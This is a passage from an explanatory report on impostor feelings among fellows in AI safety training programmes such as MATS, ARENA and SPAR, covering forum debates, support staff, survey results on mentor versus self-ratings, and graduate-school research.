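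Several replies dispute how common this ignorance is. Thomas Kwa had seen many papers at ICML, a large machine learning conference, that seemed to rest on deep models. Kwa also thought researchers may have models but sensibly trust experiments more, since a method with a weaker theoretical justification sometimes works better. Wentworth replied that perhaps 10% to 20% of researchers have deep models, and that the claim was only about the median researcher. Monson, who had attended a prominent professor's group meetings for six months, partly agreed with Wentworth. The professor mostly wanted to know what machine learning models could be made to do, and showed little interest in why. But Monson considered the professor an exceptionally good researcher, which suggests that people can do excellent work without the understanding Wentworth has in mind.

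Louis Jaburi replied that impostor feelings are less about lacking knowledge than about knowing less than other people. Jaburi didn't mind not knowing something, but was bothered by comparisons with people who knew a lot. Another commenter, Viliam, worried that someone who moves from the top of one group to the bottom of another may feel too low to learn from their new peers. If so, telling a discouraged participant to focus on learning may not be enough.

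Wentworth's percentages are impressions from papers, courses and conversations, some of them at MATS, and the post says the argument is probably not right in full generality. People who correctly notice that they lack a model are closer to Deco, a beginner with an accurate view of the gap, than to someone with impostor feelings. A mentor who picks a beginner usually knows it, so a participant who understands far less than Bengio isn't necessarily fooling anyone and can still have earned their place.

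*Imposter syndrome is not always irrational* (VictorW, 2025) defends self-doubt on different grounds. The full article, *A neurodivergent take on imposter syndrome*, imagines Alice, whose start-up wins funding and awards in its first year. Her success may have depended on one lucky meeting, and she can't rerun the year without it, so she has good reason to be unsure how skilled she is. People who have been accepted and later rejected also have a reason to expect rejection again. VictorW concludes that therapy aimed at "accurate thinking" misses the point and can harm people whose fears come from such experiences.

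The start-up example is a good argument for uncertainty, but not for impostor feelings. Even if luck makes Alice's awards weak evidence of skill, they aren't evidence that she is a fraud. The article cites no trials to support its claim about therapy, and the 80,000 Hours writer's experience suggests the opposite.

In a comment under the shorter post, VictorW suggests that people ask what led to a reaction, what they could realistically have done at the time, and what they would do differently next time, instead of asking whether the reaction was irrational. Ezra could use those questions after saying nothing in a meeting, without first deciding how good a researcher he is.

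## What the programmes do, and what surveys have found

After its winter 2023-24 programme, MATS named impostor syndrome as one of the problems that can hold back promising researchers entering AI safety. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) had made much the same point after the summer programme. MATS did not say how many participants in either cohort had impostor feelings, but it described the support it gave, surveyed participants about how much that support helped, and asked both participants and mentors to rate the participants' abilities.

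### Who supported participants in winter 2023-24

That winter, a mentor supervised each participant's research and typically spent two hours a week communicating with them. A Research Manager helped keep the project moving. A Community Manager gave emotional support, dealt with conflicts and referred people to health services.

MATS first tried research management in autumn 2023, with the participants mentored by Ethan Perez, who also mentored Chua. Every week a MATS staff member asked each participant how the project was going, what was holding it up, what computing resources they needed and whether they had any feedback for Perez, then sent him a summary. Perez found the summaries so useful that MATS made research management its main form of one-to-one coaching for the next cohort.

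The meetings were about research, but one participant also valued having someone safe to talk to about dilemmas, and another said the emotional support had really mattered, especially for a teammate who was struggling. MATS offered the meetings by default, which matters for people who, like Ezra, avoid asking for help.

MATS also ran a workshop on preventing and managing burnout, which three participants praised in the final survey. Burnout is exhaustion from prolonged stress at work, and confident people can have it, so the workshop helped with impostor feelings indirectly at most.

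### Keeping emotional support away from evaluation

Rocket and colleagues pointed out that participants have a reason to hide problems from their mentors, because mentors' opinions count towards entry to the extension phase and may also reach outside funders. If a participant doesn't understand a method that the whole project depends on, the best person to explain it is probably the mentor, whose good opinion the participant most needs.

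In summer 2023 MATS kept its coaches separate from anyone who evaluated participants. The coaches helped with planning, productivity and careers, and had a strict policy of not telling mentors what they heard. One reader of the retrospective found this interesting because participants could get help with a weakness without having to trust evaluators to judge it fairly.

Under the policy, mentors didn't hear about problems they could have fixed. Partly for this reason, MATS expanded research management and planned to tell mentors about participants' progress and obstacles, with the participants' consent. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a Research Manager passed on participants' feedback. Another liked having a way to check for anything a participant had not said directly.

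Someone with impostor feelings might dread that kind of check. A participant who admits to being lost may wonder whether the next summary will mention it. The Community Manager was a safer person to tell, because MATS still intended to keep emotional support separate from evaluation where appropriate. It did not explain when it would make an exception.

Being open about difficulties may be less risky than it feels. MATS accepted 25 of the 33 people who applied for the extension phase after summer 2023, and 36 of the 50 who applied after the winter programme. But it did not report whether participants who had admitted to difficulties did worse than the rest.

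### What MATS offers in 2026

MATS says its Research Managers now meet most fellows every week. A job advertisement from October, *Research Manager* (2026), describes them giving feedback on papers, planning projects and helping fellows grow as researchers. Applicants need empathy and good listening skills, but emotional support is not among the listed duties.

MATS's Community Managers meet fellows one to one, talk through their challenges, help each of them make a plan to flourish and connect them with other help, according to *Community Manager (Berkeley)* (2026). London got this support later. MATS was still advertising for its first community hire there in April, in *Community Manager (London)* (2026), but by November it had Community Managers in both the US and the UK.

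Both advertisements list comfort with confidential information as a desired quality in applicants. Neither mentions impostor feelings or specifies whether Community Managers share what they hear with the people who evaluate fellows. Job advertisements seldom include such details, so there may well be a rule against sharing. A fellow worried about this could ask before confiding in anyone.

MATS has also changed how it decides on extensions. In 2023-24 it considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade for a written research plan, and whether the participant had won outside funding. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) listed the endorsement and a double-blind review of the work fellows submit during the programme. Blind review prevents a fellow's reputation for struggling from lowering their mark, though the mentor who endorses them has still seen them struggle. In recent cohorts about 80% of applicants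 for the extension succeeded.

### How much the support helped

MATS asked participants what difference the Community Manager had made to them:

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Met the Community Manager just once | About half | 67% |
| Median gain in well-being | 2% | 5% |
| Median productive hours gained | 0 | 0 |
| Total productive hours gained by the cohort | 202 | 170 |

These percentages are rough, because participants had to guess how they would have felt without the support and it is hard to say what a 5% gain in well-being means. One person in the summer cohort reported a gain of 1,000%, which MATS left out of its charts. The median may have been higher in winter because the support had improved or because the participants were different.

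A low median is also to be expected for a service that most people don't need. In summer 2023, about 15% of participants accounted for most of the meetings. One had twice been "kind of freaked out" and said that talking to the Community Manager had made things much better. In winter, the Community Manager noticed that one participant was overworked and told them to take a break. Others who had felt overwhelmed or burnt out also said the service had really helped them, and several people who had hardly used it were glad to know it was there.

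None of the comments that MATS published mentions impostor feelings, so the surveys can't show whether the support reduced them. But one mostly remote participant found the Community Manager useful for learning how the programme was going for other people. That kind of information could correct a mistake like Kane's about how long everyone else was working.

Participants in the winter programme became much more confident about submitting a grant proposal. At the start, 69% felt unconfident or very unconfident about it, and by the end 82% felt confident or very confident. During the programme they wrote a research plan designed around a real funder's application form, and one of its grantmakers held a workshop on how the funder made decisions. Of the 42 who applied to that fund, 30 received money. Participants' early doubts may have been accurate, since many had probably never written a proposal.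 Practice and instruction are a sensible response to such doubts, but without a comparison group MATS could not tell how much each contributed.

### Mentors' ratings and participants' own

The most direct evidence on whether MATS participants underrate themselves comes from the same winter, when participants rated their technical depth and breadth of knowledge from 1 to 10 at the start and end of the programme. For depth, 1 meant a complete novice, 5 an average researcher in that area and 10 world class. For breadth, 10 meant being able to discuss any major alignment organisation's plans well enough that its researchers would consider the participant fluent in them.

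Mentors rated participants halfway through the programme, so MATS compared each mentor's rating with the average of the participant's two self-ratings, which served as an estimate of their self-rating at that point. Mentors' ratings averaged 7.4 for depth and 6.9 for breadth, and tended to be higher than the participants' self-ratings. MATS showed the comparison in a chart but did not report the average gap.

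Mentors had seen the participants' work and thought better of it than the participants did. Impostor feelings among many participants could explain this, but there are several other explanations.

One problem is that the method estimates participants' halfway self-ratings by averaging their ratings from the start and end of the programme. If they did most of their learning in the first half, this estimate would be too low. Their self-ratings rose over the programme by an average of 1.93 points for breadth and 1.53 for depth, so if all the improvement came in the first half, the estimate would be too low by almost a full point for breadth and about three-quarters of a point for depth.

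Mentors may also have scored generously. They had chosen these participants themselves, and people often avoid low marks even when 5 is supposed to mean average. Vaniver, a reader of the summer 2023 retrospective, thought that scores of 7 and 8 are usually neutral. A MATS mentor replied that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad about giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. They were discussing a different question, whether the participant's research should continue, but the exchange shows how differently two people can read a 7. Rocket and colleagues also warned that mentors had different standards.

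In winter 2023-24, MATS mentors thought that 23 of the 56 participants they evaluated (41%) could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team within a year if they wanted one. About ten months later, MATS followed up 18 of the 36 people who had gone on to the extension phase. It found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI) and had done so. One person had joined such a company in a role outside safety, and three of the 18 were unemployed. This suggests that the mentors were too optimistic, at least about jobs, but the evidence is weak because the year was not quite over and the follow-up covered only half of the extension group. Jobs in AI safety are also scarce, so a good researcher could easily fail to get one.

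Mentors may also have rated participants on things they had little chance to observe. A mentor who talks to a participant for two hours a week about one project doesn't learn much about whether the participant understands the plans of a dozen organisations. Participants know better than their mentors which papers they have never read. A general habit of underrating oneself should affect all four qualities in the survey, but MATS reported the gap only for depth and breadth, not for research taste or understanding of how the research might reduce risks from AI.

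MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* suggests that mentors may not judge fellows' different qualities separately. This unsigned analysis, published outside MATS's main website, covers ratings from four later cohorts. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in those scores. The analysis calls this a halo effect, meaning that a mentor who is impressed by a fellow's dedication may also give a higher mark for technical skill. Another possible explanation is that people who are good at one of these things tend to be good at the others.

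A companion analysis, MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, compared mentors' ratings of fellows with the grades that separate reviewers gave to the fellows' research plans. In three successive cohorts the correlation was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 1 would mean the two ranked fellows identically and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The grades are therefore weak evidence for or against mentors' high opinions of fellows. They also had almost no relation to whether fellows later published papers, and in summer 2023 some participants neglected their plans because they already had funding or because their mentor told them to get on with their research, so a fellow who gets a poor grade has learned little about whether they belong at MATS.

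Even a real gap would show only that participants rate their own abilities lower than their mentors do. MATS did not report asking participants whether they feared being found out.

### Worries that may be accurate

Towards the end of the 2024 extension phase, MATS surveyed 16 participants about their career plans. After months of research, at least 60% still worried about their technical readiness or about meeting the experience requirements for technical jobs, and between 30% and 50% questioned whether research roles suited them.

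Some of this could be impostor feelings, but the participants also gave concrete reasons. Leading AI companies were asking for three to five years of engineering experience, and a participant who has one year is right to see a problem. The employment results also suggest that the concerns were justified. MATS concluded that it had not fully dealt with concerns about technical readiness, and proposed career coaching, backup plans and help preparing for applications. These would help someone who lacks the experience more than reassurance would.

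The same participants valued their Research Managers for emotional support and listening, as well as for project management. Some junior participants weren't sure how to use a manager, and others wanted staff to be more proactive so that nobody would "fall through the cracks". Staff who wait for people to come to them could easily miss a participant who hides their difficulties.

### ARENA and SPAR

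ARENA's autumn 2025 course had features that might help with impostor feelings, although ARENA's report on the course does not discuss such feelings. Teaching assistants were available throughout for individual questions, and participants described them as patient and relaxed. One participant said they would not have got through the course without their peers and the assistants. Participants could also talk one to one with people from the previous course who now worked in AI safety.

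At the end of each day, participants filled in a two-minute form where they could raise concerns and say how their pair programming had gone. ARENA used the answers to match people with the partners they worked with best. With a daily form, staff can notice a bad pairing within a day or two, and participants may find it easier to report a problem with a partner there than in person. ARENA said the approach had already shown benefits but published no comparison with random pairs.

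Of the 26 people who said what they had gained most from the course, 13 mentioned the confidence to take on technical AI safety work. Average self-ratings also rose, from 3.7 to 6.1 out of 10 for understanding the inner workings of models and from 4.2 to 7.0 for testing them. Beginners who have learned something ought to be more confident, so these gains don't show that anyone had been underrating themselves. The report doesn't compare self-ratings with results from ARENA's coding test, which would be a first step towards finding out whether anyone had.

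SPAR's advice addresses an earlier stage, telling applicants that many past mentees did not meet every requirement listed for their project. MATS also encourages people who don't meet all its criteria to apply, and says that several past fellows had not strongly expected to get in. This advice can stop people from ruling themselves out. It may also help after acceptance, because a mentee who notices that they lack a listed skill can see this as normal rather than as proof that they were accepted by mistake. It does not replace support during the project, when a remote mentee may have nobody nearby to ask.

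### Mentoring and competition in graduate school

In a survey of 1,476 graduate students, those with stronger impostor feelings tended to report worse mentoring, more competition and more isolation. MATS, SPAR and ARENA have not measured whether impostor feelings vary with participants' surroundings. The result could matter for them because MATS and SPAR rely heavily on mentors, all three programmes are competitive to enter, and SPAR's mentees work remotely.

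The survey does not show that poor mentoring causes impostor feelings, because it asked about feelings and surroundings at the same time. A student who expects to be exposed as a fraud may avoid their adviser, get less help and then rate the mentoring as poor. Such a student may also take neutral comments as criticism and see classmates as rivals. Depression could also make a person feel both fraudulent and isolated.

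The findings on mentoring are not consistent either. Researchers at North Carolina State University found no link between graduate students' impostor feelings and having a caring adviser. This may be because kindness is easy to discount, as Ezra discounted his supervisor's praise. Help with a particular problem might matter more than warmth, but a survey about caring advisers would not measure that. To find out whether mentoring reduces impostor feelings, researchers would have to randomly assign some students to better mentoring and compare them with the rest.
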